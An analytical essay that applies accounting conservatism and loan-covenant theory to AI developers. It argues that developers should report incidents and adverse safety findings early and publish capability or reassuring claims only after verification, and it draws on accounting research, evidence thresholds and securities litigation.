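# Asymmetric timeliness rules for AI developers: early reporting of incidents, later publication of capability claims

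## The idea and its origin in accounting

An asymmetric timeliness rule would require AI developers to report bad news early, even on incomplete evidence, and to hold back good news until someone has checked it. A company that suspected someone had used its model to break into a hospital's network would have to report the suspicion within days. A company that believed its model could read X-rays better than radiologists would have to test the claim before advertising it.

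The companies at issue are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define the category by the amount of computing power used in training. Frontier developers commonly publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. These tests are called evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw without help, and others measure whether a safeguard holds when testers try to get around it. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model report (also called a "system card" or "transparency report") that describes the model's capabilities, the tests and the risks.

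Bad news here means an incident in which a model caused or nearly caused harm, or an adverse evaluation finding, which is a test result showing that a model is more dangerous, or a safeguard weaker, than the company believed. Good news includes capability claims, which are public statements that a model can do something valuable or new, and reassuring claims, which are statements that a model lacks some dangerous ability or that a safeguard works. Reassuring claims should not be rushed out, even though they sound like safety information, because people relax their precautions in response, and if the claim is false, those precautions are still needed.

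### Conservatism

Accountants have for centuries followed a rule of this kind, called conservatism, which an old adage states as "anticipate no profits but anticipate all losses". *Conservatism Research* (Basu, 2009) traces the practice back to about 1400, when merchants were already recording losses on unsold goods because, in the words of one entry from 1406, "their price has gone down". France wrote the principle into its commercial code in 1673. Under this rule, a merchant who bought cloth for 100 and could now replace it for 80 records a loss of 20 immediately. If the price rises to 120 instead, the merchant records no gain until the cloth is sold.

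The modern definition comes from Basu (1997), in *The conservatism principle and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings*. In Basu's account, earnings reflect bad news more quickly than good news because accountants demand more verification to recognise a gain than a loss. The delay is a by-product of the time it takes to verify gains.

*Econometrics of the Basu Asymmetric Timeliness Coefficient and Accounting Conservatism* (Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev, 2013) points out that conservatism in Basu's sense carries new information because it responds to events. A company that always values its assets low, whatever has happened, is merely pessimistic and gives its readers no new information. An AI developer could make the same mistake by attaching the same stern warnings to every model it releases, since readers could not then tell which model had failed a test.

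US accounting rules treat the two sides of a lawsuit differently. Suppose company A has sued company B for $10 million, and the lawyers on both sides think A will probably win. B must record the loss now. Under a 1975 standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, a company must do so when the loss is probable, meaning likely to occur, and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), an exhibit in the US audit regulator's rulebook, reprints these conditions. But according to Deloitte's *3.1 Overview*, part of the accounting firm's guide to the current rules, A should usually leave its gain out of its accounts until the gain is realised, even if A considers it probable.

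If B's lawyers thought defeat only "reasonably possible", which the standard defines as more than remote but less than likely, B would not deduct the loss from its earnings. It would describe the dispute in the notes to its accounts, with an estimate of the possible loss or a statement that it cannot make one. In the standard's example of a tax dispute, a company expects to owe $2 million on one point and might owe $8 million more on another, depending on how the court reads the law. It records the $2 million and discloses the possible further $8 million if that loss is reasonably possible. A may also mention its possible winnings in its notes, but under the rule in Deloitte's *3.7 Gain Contingency Disclosure* it must avoid misleading readers about how likely they are. The standard gives no percentages for these terms, and Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* notes that companies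 have to use judgment in applying the definitions.

One exception in the lawsuit rule would be awkward to copy. If a potential claimant has shown no awareness of having a claim, the company doesn't have to disclose anything unless it thinks a claim is probable and a bad outcome is at least reasonably possible. That seems fair for a patent dispute, but people harmed by an AI system may not know that a model was involved. An AI rule with the same exception would let developers stay silent in some of the cases where outsiders most need to know.

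Standard setters have become uneasy about conservatism. Jackson, Shan and Taylor (2020), in *Asymmetric Timeliness in Earnings*, describe how FASB's statements of principle moved away from it, until the 2018 text left out prudence as "inconsistent with neutrality". The worry is that biased accounts misinform readers. Earlier critics added that overstating a cost this year inflates profit in a later year. Basu quotes a 1941 reply by Wilcox and Hassler, who held that in business "assets tend to escape and liabilities tend to adhere", so doubtful assets and doubtful liabilities do not deserve equal treatment. Basu's own defence is that a practice this widespread presumably solves some problem. The leading candidate, which Ross Watts developed, is that outsiders cannot easily check what managers tell them. That the practice solves a problem is only a presumption, since a practice can persist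 after the reason for it has gone. Still, FASB kept issuing asymmetric rules while disowning the principle. Since 2001, for instance, US companies have had to test the goodwill from acquisitions for falls in value.

### Measuring the asymmetry

Basu's 1997 paper turned the adage into something researchers could estimate. The method compares a company's earnings with the return on its shares over the same year:

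X/P = α₀ + α₁D + β₀R + β₁(D × R) + ε

- X is earnings per share for the year and P is the share price when the year began, so X/P is earnings per dollar of opening price.
- R is the return on the shares. It stands in for news, on the assumption that the share price absorbs all public information about the company's value as it comes out.
- D equals 1 if R is negative and 0 otherwise.
- β₀ is the slope for good news, meaning how much of a rise in value shows up in the same year's earnings.
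- β₁ is the extra slope for bad news. Researchers call it the asymmetric timeliness coefficient, and the full slope for bad news is β₀ + β₁.
- α₀ and α₁ set the baseline level of earnings in good years and its shift in bad ones, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

Earlier studies had usually made returns the dependent variable, to examine how investors react to earnings. Basu used earnings instead because he wanted to know what accountants do with news.

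Basu's pooled estimates, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, were 0.059 for β₀ and 0.216 for β₁. If a share starts the year at $100 and rises to $120, R is 0.20, and the good news adds 0.059 × 0.20 = 0.0118 to X/P, or about $1.18 a share. If it falls to $80 instead, the slope is 0.059 + 0.216 = 0.275, and the bad news subtracts 0.275 × 0.20 = 0.055, or $5.50 a share. A $20 loss therefore reduces that year's earnings by about 4.7 times as much as a $20 gain raises them. Basu reported that earnings were two to six times as sensitive to negative returns as to positive ones. The equation explained only about a tenth of the variation in earnings, so it describes averages and is a poor guide to any particular company.

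Earnings should also reflect bad news all at once and good news gradually. Basu found signs of this, since falls in earnings persisted less than rises did. A company that learns its factory will earn less over the next ten years writes down the factory's value immediately, and later years start from that lower value. If it learns the factory will earn more, it reports the extra profit each year as the money comes in.

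The asymmetry has persisted even as official support for it has declined. Jackson and colleagues ran the regression on 216,536 company-years from 1970 to 2019 and found that the extra slope for bad news grew each decade, from 0.094 in the 1970s to 0.375 in the 2010s. The slope for good news fell, and was slightly negative in their full sample. They attribute this to more companies reporting losses while their shares rise, often because accounting rules treat spending on research and software as a cost rather than an investment. When the good-news slope is so close to zero, the ratio of sensitivity to bad news over sensitivity to good news is not very meaningful.

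In the model that Ball and colleagues build, accountants treat good and bad news differently when checking it is possible but difficult, as with news about the value of existing assets or the likely cost of a lawsuit. They record news that is easy to verify immediately, whether good or bad, such as cash received or the number of boxes in the warehouse. They record other news late, whether good or bad, such as a change in the company's growth prospects. Jackson and colleagues offer some support for this model. They split earnings into parts that follow the whole market, the industry and the individual company, and found the asymmetry almost entirely in the company's own part, which outsiders have the most trouble verifying. By the same reasoning, an asymmetric rule for AI developers would add little where anyone can rerun a public test on a released model, and more where the evidence is in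 a developer's private logs.

Dietrich, Muller and Riedl argued in 2007 that the regression can indicate asymmetry where there is none, because earnings announcements themselves move share prices, making R partly a result of X, and because sorting companies by the sign of R distorts the slopes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the critics showed that data without any asymmetry could still produce the appearance of conservatism. Ball and colleagues reply that the objection would hold if Basu had wanted to know how strongly prices respond to earnings, but he wanted to know average earnings for a given return. They argue that ordinary regression estimates this without bias if the equation has the right shape, and that sorting by R does no damage because R is held fixed. In their model, β₁ is zero without conservatism and positive with it, though the proof assumes normally distributed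 news whose components move together in the same way in good years and bad.

In a companion paper, *On Estimating Conditional Conservatism*, Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev (2013) accept that the regression has a different bias. Patatoukas and Thomas had exposed it by showing that the regression makes last year's earnings appear to respond asymmetrically to this year's news. The companion paper traces the problem to lasting differences between companies in expected earnings and returns. Once each company has its own baseline, the asymmetry is smaller but still statistically significant. In *Identifying Conditional Conservatism in Financial Accounting Data*, Dutta and Patatoukas (2017) still distrust the coefficient, which they predict will be positive even without conservatism. But they find other evidence of conservatism, because accounting adjustments for bad news vary much more than those for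 good news, mainly as a result of write-downs. The practice therefore looks real even to people who distrust the usual measure of it, but the figure of 4.7 deserves much less confidence.

Nobody could run this regression on AI safety. Share prices give researchers an outside record of the news, which they can use to tell when a company's accounts were late, but no market price reflects a failed safety test that only the developer knows about. Accounts also tend to correct themselves, because a gain the accountant delayed recording eventually turns into cash, whereas a false statement about a model can stand until somebody tests it.

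### How sure is sure enough

Accounting expresses its standards of proof in words such as "probable". Simple arithmetic converts these words into an evidence threshold, which is how sure a developer must be of something before it is required or allowed to report it.

Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a suspected failure is real. A false alarm costs F and a missed failure costs M. Reporting goes wrong only if the failure turns out not to be real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence goes wrong only if the failure is real, so its expected cost is p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

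p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

If a missed failure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 20), the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

For a favourable claim, publishing too early is the worse mistake. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, and suppose that acting on a false claim does 20 units of harm, while waiting to publish a true one does 1. The expected harm is 20(1 − q) from publishing and q from waiting, so publishing does less expected harm only when q exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

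| How many times worse the graver mistake is | Report a suspected failure above | Publish a favourable claim above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

The asymmetry comes entirely from the difference in costs. If the two mistakes are equally bad, both thresholds are 50% and there is no case for unequal rules. An opponent of the rule could therefore dispute the 20-to-1 cost ratio. For example, a true claim about a medical tool might help patients from the day it appears, so that waiting costs 10 instead of 1. The threshold for publishing would then fall to 20/30, or 67%.

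A threshold of 5% also produces many false alarms. Even when the rule works as intended, about nineteen in twenty of the reports that only just clear the threshold will turn out to be wrong, so early reports have to be easy to file and withdraw. F is also not really a constant. A regulator with a small staff and a thousand weak reports may miss the serious one. As that danger grows, each further false alarm does more harm, and the threshold should rise. M should count only the harm that a report could prevent, which may be little if nobody is in a position to act.

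Without a rule, developers would probably set a higher threshold for reporting than the public would want, because much of the harm from a missed failure falls on other people, while the embarrassment of a false alarm falls mostly on the company. A developer that considered only the harm to itself, and rated a false alarm and a missed failure at 5 each, would wait until it was 50% sure before reporting.

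Instead of choosing immediately between reporting and saying nothing, a developer can often investigate for a week first. Suppose the investigation would show whether the failure is real, and let d be the extra harm a real failure would do during that week. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from reporting now and p × d from waiting, so the developer should report at once when p exceeds F/(F + d). With F = 1 and d = 20, the threshold is 5% again. With d = 0.5, for a fault that does its damage slowly, it is 67%, and checking first is usually better. A low threshold therefore makes sense mainly for failures that can do great harm during the investigation.

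### Speed, proof and audience

"Report early" can refer to speed, the standard of proof or the audience, and much disagreement about disclosure rules seems to come from confusing these. Speed is how long a developer has to report once the clock starts. The standard of proof is how sure the developer must be before the clock starts. The audience is whoever receives the report, such as a regulator in confidence, the affected customers or the public.

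A lawmaker can set each of these separately. A law could demand a report within 24 hours of a developer confirming an incident, but a developer that took three months to confirm it would still be on time. A law that gave two weeks from the first reasonable suspicion would often produce an earlier report. The lawsuit rule in accounting varies only the standard of proof. B's loss and A's gain go into the same kind of public accounts on the same annual or quarterly calendar, and the difference in timing that Basu measured follows from the difference in proof.

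The threshold for reporting a possible failure depends on who receives the report. A mistaken report to a regulator might waste a few days of an official's time. The same mistake in public could frighten customers, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help attackers exploit it before the developer has repaired it. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm if only the regulator hears it and 10 if it is public, while a missed failure does 20 either way. The threshold is then about 5% for telling the regulator and 33% for telling the public. A developer that was 15% sure of a failure would have to tell the regulator that day, but could reasonably wait to tell the public until it knew more.

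## The contracting argument for early bad news

A developer that counts only its own losses will report a failure later than the public would want. Banks have long had a similar problem with the companies they lend to, and the early recording of losses is part of how they deal with it. In 2003 the accounting scholar Ross Watts made this one of four explanations for conservatism:

- Contracting. Lenders and managers make agreements that depend on a company's reported figures, and conservative figures limit how far managers can exploit what they alone know.
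- Litigation. Shareholders are likelier to sue a company that overstated its profits than one that understated them.
- Taxation. Where tax follows reported profit, a company that records losses early and gains late pays its tax later.
- Regulation. Standard setters attract more blame when a company with inflated accounts collapses than when a healthy company looks weaker than it is.

The tax explanation has no obvious counterpart in AI. The regulatory explanation probably does, since an official who accepted a false assurance about a dangerous model would face more anger than one who delayed accepting a true one. But this only explains why officials might like an unequal rule, not why the public should want one. The contracting explanation does give the public a reason, and researchers have tested its predictions.

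### How a covenant works

Suppose a company borrows $60 million from a bank, ignoring interest. If the company ends up worth $100 million, the bank gets its $60 million back and the shareholders keep $40 million. If it ends up worth $200 million, the bank still gets $60 million. If it ends up worth $30 million, the bank gets $30 million and the shareholders get nothing. The bank therefore cares far more about how badly the company could do than about how well it could do.

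Suppose business has been poor and the company is worth only $65 million, which leaves $5 million for the shareholders. The managers could put everything into a venture with an even chance of leaving the company worth $110 million or $10 million. This would lower the company's expected value by $5 million, to $60 million. But the shareholders' expected share would rise from $5 million to $25 million, while the bank's would fall from $60 million to $35 million. Economists call this kind of switch to a riskier business "asset substitution".

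The managers will know about the company's troubles before the bank does, and they have reasons to keep quiet. In *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, from the Terry College of Business, accounting professor John Campbell explains that a chief executive who fears dismissal will delay bad news, hoping that good news will arrive to offset it. A manager may also have collected a bonus and left by the time the troubles become known.

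Banks protect themselves with covenants, which are promises written into the loan, and many covenants limit a figure in the company's accounts. Zhang (2008), in *The contracting benefits of accounting conservatism to lenders and borrowers*, gives the example of a promise that debt will not exceed three times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A company with $60 million of debt and $24 million of such earnings has a ratio of 2.5. If it then writes $6 million off the value of unsold stock, earnings fall to $18 million, the ratio rises to 3.3 and the company has broken its promise. The bank can now raise the interest rate, demand earlier repayment or ask for more collateral. Lenders may also be able to veto risky investments, acquisitions and dividends, according to Ball, Robin and Sadka (2007), in *Is Financial Reporting Shaped by Equity Markets or by Debt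 Markets?* The write-down therefore lets the bank intervene before managers take risks with the company's remaining assets.

If the managers could keep the stock at its old value until they gave up trying to sell it, the ratio would stay at 2.5 and the bank would have no say while there was still money to protect. The same would happen if they recorded the $6 million loss but offset it with $6 million of profit from a contract they only hoped to win. The covenant works best if the accounts record losses early and gains late.

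Borrowers have a reason to accept this. A lender with no protection would charge more or refuse to lend, so a company that commits to conservative accounts should get a cheaper loan.

### Evidence from managers and lenders

Managers seem to hold bad news back when the choice is theirs. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers hold back bad news but let good news leak, share prices should move more when bad news is announced, because investors will already have heard much of the good news. They found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. According to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, the tests used changes in dividends and managers' own earnings forecasts, and the gap narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that barred companies from tipping off favoured investors.

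The evidence is indirect because the delay is inferred from share prices. The narrowing could also mean either that the rule led managers to release bad news sooner or that it only stopped good news from leaking. In the second case, investors heard the bad news no earlier than before.

This finding can be reconciled with Basu's, that earnings reflect bad news faster than good, because earnings follow rules that auditors enforce, whereas managers decide for themselves when to issue a forecast. Conservative accounting may partly correct for managers' tendency to delay bad news elsewhere. A developer's blog posts and launch announcements are more like forecasts than audited accounts, so without a rule, bad news will probably appear in them late.

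Zhang tested whether conservative accounting triggers loan covenants. Zhang started with 4,339 companies whose shares had lost more than 30% in at least one month of 1999 or 2000, because companies in trouble are more likely to breach their covenants. Zhang then narrowed the sample to the 327 that had substantial debt, enough years of data and a loan contract Zhang could find. Of these, 98 later disclosed a breach. Zhang measured each company's conservatism before the loan in four ways, two of them based on Basu's regression, and controlled for factors including the company's size, its debt and how far its shares had fallen.

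More conservative companies were more likely to break a covenant. On one measure, a company at the third quartile of conservatism was 9.89% more likely to do so than one at the first. All four measures pointed the same way, although the result for the measure based on Basu's slopes is not statistically significant in Zhang's table. Zhang also expected conservative companies to break their covenants sooner, but only one of the four measures supported this. That is a real gap in the evidence, because the argument depends on lenders getting the warning in time. The additional breaches could mean that lenders received warnings they would otherwise have missed, but they could also include false alarms.

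The evidence on interest rates is better. In the 314 cases where Zhang knew the rate, conservative borrowers paid lower rates by all four measures of conservatism. By one measure, the difference between the quartiles was 38 basis points (0.38 of a percentage point), while the median loan cost 150 basis points above the benchmark rate. On a loan of $50 million, about the average in the sample, that would save $190,000 a year. Lenders apparently value conservatism enough to accept lower rates for it, unless they were rewarding something that goes along with it, such as careful management.

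Ball, Robin and Sadka compared countries instead of companies. They ran Basu's regression for each of 22 countries, using 78,949 company-years between 1992 and 2003, and checked whether the results varied with the size of the country's debt and equity markets. If accounts exist mainly to inform shareholders, companies in countries with bigger stock markets should record both gains and losses sooner. Bigger debt markets should go with faster recording of losses alone if lenders drive the demand. Companies in countries with larger debt markets did record losses sooner, and the size of the stock market made no reliable difference. An earlier version, *Are Timeliness and Conservatism Due to Debt or Equity Markets?* (2004), found no evident connection between the size of either market and how soon companies recorded gains.

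The study uses tens of thousands of company-years, but its final comparison has only 22 data points, one per country. Countries with large debt markets also differ from others in many ways. The authors controlled for legal origins, corruption and creditors' rights, but they acknowledge that a factor they left out could explain the result.

They also found that the size of the debt market was unrelated to a general habit of understating values. Lenders seem to want accounts that respond to bad news, and to have little use for ones that always understate values.

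Some companies can persuade lenders to wait for bad news. Mukherjee, Wang and Okur studied 29,473 company-years from US companies between 1996 and 2017. According to a summary from the American Accounting Association, moving from a low-ability to a high-ability manager was associated with about 16.66% less conservatism, even when the company had broken a covenant or faced a higher risk of default. Investors and lenders were more accepting of the delay when the company's communications suggested a culture of integrity. A developer with a good reputation for safety might ask for similar patience, but its delay could hurt people who never agreed to trust it, whereas lenders who misjudge a company lose their own money.

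### When false alarms cost too much

Theorists disagree about whether conservatism improves loan contracts. Gigler, Kanodia and Venugopalan (2009), in *Accounting Conservatism and the Efficiency of Debt Contracts*, modelled a loan with the best possible covenant for each degree of conservatism. They found that conservatism made the contract less efficient, contrary to what Watts had suggested.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 borrowers, 80 have healthy projects and 20 have failing ones. Neutral accounts flag 16 of the failing projects and 8 of the healthy ones. Conservative accounts flag 19 of the failing projects, but also 24 of the healthy ones. The lender shuts down every flagged project. Closing a healthy project wastes $10 million, and letting a failing one run wastes $20 million.

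| | Failing projects missed | Healthy projects closed | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral accounts | 4 | 8 | $160 million |
| Conservative accounts | 1 | 24 | $260 million |

Conservative accounts catch three more failures than neutral ones but raise sixteen more false alarms, so they save money only if a missed failure costs more than 16/3, or about 5.3, times as much as a false alarm. If letting a failing project run wasted $100 million, the total cost would be $480 million with neutral accounts and $340 million with conservative ones.

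The dissent of Gigler and colleagues goes further than this example. *Covenant Tightness and Conservatism* (Lu, Sapra and Venugopalan, 2018) describes the best accounts in Gigler and colleagues' model as always leaning towards optimism. But the model assumes that borrower and lender have the same information and that the borrower cannot change the project after taking the money. Those assumptions remove most of the dangers that made the bank want early warnings.

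Lu and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original paper, bring back the second danger, that the borrower can secretly make the project riskier, as the managers did in the $65 million example. A tight covenant then helps indirectly. It gives the lender more chances to block further investment, so the lender faces less risk and asks for a smaller repayment. With less to repay, the shareholders have more to lose from a gamble and less reason to take one. The drawback is that the lender sometimes blocks investments worth making. Conservatism is more likely to be worthwhile in this setting, and in some cases it helps even without the secret gamble.

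So the dispute depends on whether the borrower can misbehave unseen and on what happens after an alarm. My invented lender shut down every suspect project, but real lenders are more forgiving and usually respond to a breach by negotiating. Lu and colleagues cite research that found 15% to 20% of loans in breach in any given quarter, and other research that found about half of the companies that broke a covenant got a waiver. They also cite Li, who found that conservatism does harm when renegotiation is expensive.

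For AI, this suggests that early reporting is most defensible when the response can start small, with a regulator asking questions and closing the case if nothing is wrong. If every report automatically took a model off the market, reports based on weak evidence would seriously harm developers and customers, and it would make sense to require stronger evidence before reporting.

### The neutrality objection

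Someone deciding whether to buy or sell a share needs different things from a company's accounts than a bank does. If a share is worth $50, a shareholder who sells it for $40 because the accounts understate the company's value loses $10, and so does a buyer who pays $60 because the accounts overstate it. Errors in either direction harm investors, so unbiased figures serve them best.

Standard setters have largely agreed with this reader. FASB once accepted that conservatism had a place in accounting because business is uncertain, though it warned against deliberately understating profits. In 2010 it dropped conservatism from its framework because it conflicted with neutrality, as Western Kentucky University notes. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules apply in many other countries, removed the related idea of prudence the same year. Its earlier framework had treated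 prudence and neutrality as compatible, as long as companies did not use prudence to build hidden reserves, according to the IFRS Foundation's staff paper for the board, *Prudence*.

The IASB's change caused confusion, and a later IFRS Foundation staff paper records that many respondents asked for prudence back. The board restored the word in 2018 with a mild meaning. Disclosure Hub's *The IASB's conceptual framework* (2018) quotes the new text, which defines prudence as "caution when making judgements under conditions of uncertainty". The text forbids understating assets as well as overstating them, and says that prudence does not imply a need for asymmetry. IFAC's *Never Ending Story Prudence and IFRS* (2015) had criticised the draft, arguing that many people regard asymmetry as the essence of prudence and that the board was "defining away a conflict" with neutrality.

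The board did allow asymmetric rules in particular standards, and ACCA's *The Conceptual Framework* gives the treatment of lawsuits as an example. The board holds that asymmetry may be useful in some cases but is not a general requirement of good accounts.

Defenders of conservatism reply that the objection misunderstands what accounts are for. Kothari, Ramanna and Skinner (2010), in *Implications for GAAP from an analysis of positive research in accounting*, argue that audited accounts serve mainly to let owners and lenders check how managers have used their money. On this view, a cautious balance sheet is valuable because it gives a lower bound on what lenders could recover, and the information it gives shareholders is a by-product. Ball, Robin and Sadka add that shareholders can get good news from many sources, whereas a lender's right to intervene usually depends on the accounts.

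Conservatism can also be defended on behalf of shareholders. *Conservatism as a Defining Principle for Accounting* argues that qualities such as "relevance" and "faithful representation" are too vague to settle what a company should record, and that conservatism is a sharper rule that gives investors information they need about uncertainty.

I find the neutrality objection persuasive about what a report should contain, but less so about when it is due. If an AI developer honestly estimates a 15% chance that a safeguard has failed, an unequal rule could require it to send that estimate to a regulator immediately. The developer would not need to exaggerate it. Some bias would remain, because the public would have heard the tentative bad news but not the tentative good news. Readers who know the rule can allow for that, though a hospital choosing between two models would still lack facts it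 could use.

*Debtholders' Demand for Conservatism* warns that excessive conservatism can let managers create hidden reserves, which the company may later reverse at its shareholders' discretion. A developer could similarly overstate a weakness at launch, then announce a dramatic improvement a few months later.

### Who stands in the lender's place

Some premises of the contracting argument carry over easily to AI. Developers know more than outsiders about unreleased models and their own private logs. Sounding optimistic to customers and investors helps them sell products and raise money. An executive may well have sold shares or changed jobs before a hidden flaw causes damage.

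The developer's owners face a gamble similar to the shareholders'. If a company worth $50 billion caused an accident that did $500 billion of harm, its owners could lose their $50 billion, and others would bear the remaining $450 billion. If the accident never happened, the owners would keep the profits. It is less clear who corresponds to the bank.

The public bears much of the risk but, unlike a bank, it also shares in the gains. A better model might speed up medical research or make software cheaper, so the public loses something whenever a true capability claim is delayed. This weakens the case for delaying good news more than the case for reporting bad news early. The public also never agreed to the risk and receives no interest for bearing it. A borrower that gives its lender poor protection pays a higher interest rate, which gives it a reason to offer better protection. A developer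 pays no such premium to people who are not its customers, so a law may have to do what bargaining does in a loan.

In Zhang's study, lenders accepted lower interest rates from more conservative borrowers, which is evidence that they value conservatism. Nobody has comparable evidence for an asymmetric timeliness rule in AI. A legislature could impose one that does more harm than good, and there would be no price from which to detect the mistake.

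Governments could act for the public, much as a trustee acts for scattered bondholders who cannot organise themselves, and they have the power to respond to a warning. But a government may also want its own country's developers to stay ahead, or may be a large customer itself. Its interests then look more like a shareholder's.

A large business customer could write early notice into its contract with the developer. For example, a bank that relies on a model to screen payments could require the developer to tell it within a day of suspecting that the model's safeguards had failed. But such a customer would be protecting itself first, and would have little reason to insist on warnings about harm to strangers.

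Insurers are the most similar to the bank. An insurer collects a fixed premium and pays out when things go wrong, so, like a lender, it cares mainly about the downside, and it can offer a discount to a developer that reports problems early. But with a policy limit of $100 million, an insurer loses the same amount from an accident that costs $100 million as from one that costs $5 billion. It therefore has no extra financial incentive to prevent losses above the limit, which include most of the damage from the catastrophes that worry people most.

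### Whether a safety framework is a covenant

A developer's safety framework resembles a covenant in form, since it attaches a promised response to a threshold, such as a model's being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The resemblance weakens when we ask who controls each step:

| | Loan covenant | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms | Borrower and lender | The developer |
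| Who measures compliance | The borrower, under outside accounting rules and with an auditor | The developer, largely with tests it chooses |
| Who can change the terms | Borrower and lender, by agreement | The developer |
| Who gains power after a breach | The lender | Nobody, unless a law or contract says so |

Borrowers also prepare their own accounts, so self-measurement does not set AI developers far apart from them. But other people write the accounting rules and check the result, which restrains borrowers. Some loan contracts go further and include what Zhang describes as "fixed GAAP" clauses, under which later changes in accounting methods do not affect the covenant, so a borrower cannot escape a breach by switching methods. A developer could likewise appear to move back below a threshold by replacing a hard test with an easier one, even if its model were just as dangerous. A clause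 that fixed the test would prevent this.

A developer's power to amend its own framework matters more. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, under which it would hold back its own models if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors did. A promise to pause is the part of a safety framework most like a strict covenant, because it binds the company when keeping it would hurt the business most.

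A borrower that wanted to remove such a promise would have to ask its lender. The lender might refuse, or might agree in return for concessions such as more frequent reports or the right to send in its own inspectors. Anthropic did not need a counterparty's consent. Outsiders could see the change, and some objected to it. The Next Web, in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026), reported on a statement whose organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cited the February decision. A company may lose customers or staff over such criticism, but this criticism came nine months after the decision and gave the critics no power over Anthropic's models.

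Anthropic may still have been right to make the change. If competitors would have carried on anyway, a pause by one company might have done little for the public, and a sensible counterparty might have granted the waiver. Lenders grant waivers about half the time. The problem is that Anthropic both granted the waiver and stood to gain from it.

This limits what early reporting can achieve alone. A bank benefits when a borrower records a loss early because the recorded loss gives the bank the right to act. If a developer promptly told the public that a model had crossed a threshold, but could then rewrite the threshold, the public would know more but have little extra protection. A reporting rule would protect the public more if the report went to someone who could insist on the promised safeguards and whose agreement the developer needed before changing them.

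Developers could fairly object that safety tests go out of date quickly, and that an outsider with a veto might keep them tied to a bad test. Lenders face the same problem when a borrower's business changes. They usually let the borrower propose new terms, and the old ones stay in force until both sides agree.

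## How lawsuits encourage and discourage disclosure

Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, though they have no veto over its safety framework. Watts's litigation explanation for accounting conservatism depends on which shareholders can sue. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 because its managers have announced that a new product works. It doesn't, and the shares are really worth $40. Everyone who buys at $50 overpays by $10, and when the truth comes out, they can cite the public statement and the fall in price as evidence.

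If managers keep quiet about a product that works better than outsiders realise, shares worth $50 might trade at $40. Many of the people who lose out would have bought shares had they known, and they have no claim. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that only people who bought or sold shares can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. Shareholders who sold too cheaply can sometimes sue. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued because they had sold after the company falsely denied being in merger talks. But a company that says nothing about its good news usually breaks no rule.

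Under Rule 10b-5, plaintiffs must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the magnitude. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion (an expected loss of $200 million) can therefore matter more than a certain loss of $50 million. This test is closer to the low evidence thresholds that suit dangerous failures than to the accounting test of whether a loss is "probable".

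The rule puts less pressure on companies that keep quiet. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth does. Unless some other rule requires it to speak, a developer that never discussed its safeguards has less to correct when it learns that they don't work than one that told investors they do.

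### Do lawsuits bring bad news forward?

Delaying disclosure makes a lawsuit more expensive for a company. If new investors buy a million shares a day at $10 too much, and none resell before the price falls, they could claim $50 million in losses when the company discloses the problem after five trading days and $600 million when it waits sixty. Early disclosure also makes it harder to argue that managers hid what they knew.

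Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, checked whether managers behave accordingly, using disclosures by 93 US companies from 1981 to 1990. The companies disclosed earnings news ahead of about 25% of the quarterly results that contained a large negative surprise, and ahead of less than 10% of the rest. Good news tended to come as a figure or range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a vaguer statement about the current quarter. Managers were apparently willing to release bad news before they could put a number on it.

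Even so, about three-quarters of the worst results came without a warning. This fits Kothari and colleagues' finding that managers, on average, delay bad news. Fear of lawsuits seems to weaken that tendency but not reverse it.

Companies that warn investors early can still be sued. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found that companies had issued warnings more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that did not. The warnings may not have caused the suits, because managers with the worst news have the most reason both to warn and to expect a suit. Skinner also found that earlier disclosure was associated with smaller settlements. *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (Field, Lowry and Shu, 2005) used a method that allows disclosure and lawsuits to affect each other. It found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits and some evidence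 that it deters them.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed more when the threat of shareholder lawsuits weakened. They studied derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, usually for mismanagement. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states passed laws that required shareholders to ask the board to act before bringing such a suit. Boards seldom agree to sue their own members, so the laws made these suits much harder to bring. Because states acted in different years, the researchers could compare companies newly covered by a law with companies that were not. Covered companies went on to issue more earnings forecasts, file more voluntary announcements and write longer discussions of their results. The effect came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative suits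 or had more uncertain businesses.

Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied court decisions that changed the risk of securities fraud suits. After a 1999 ruling made such suits harder to bring in the western states, companies there issued fewer forecasts than companies elsewhere. The difference was mainly in forecasts of bad news.

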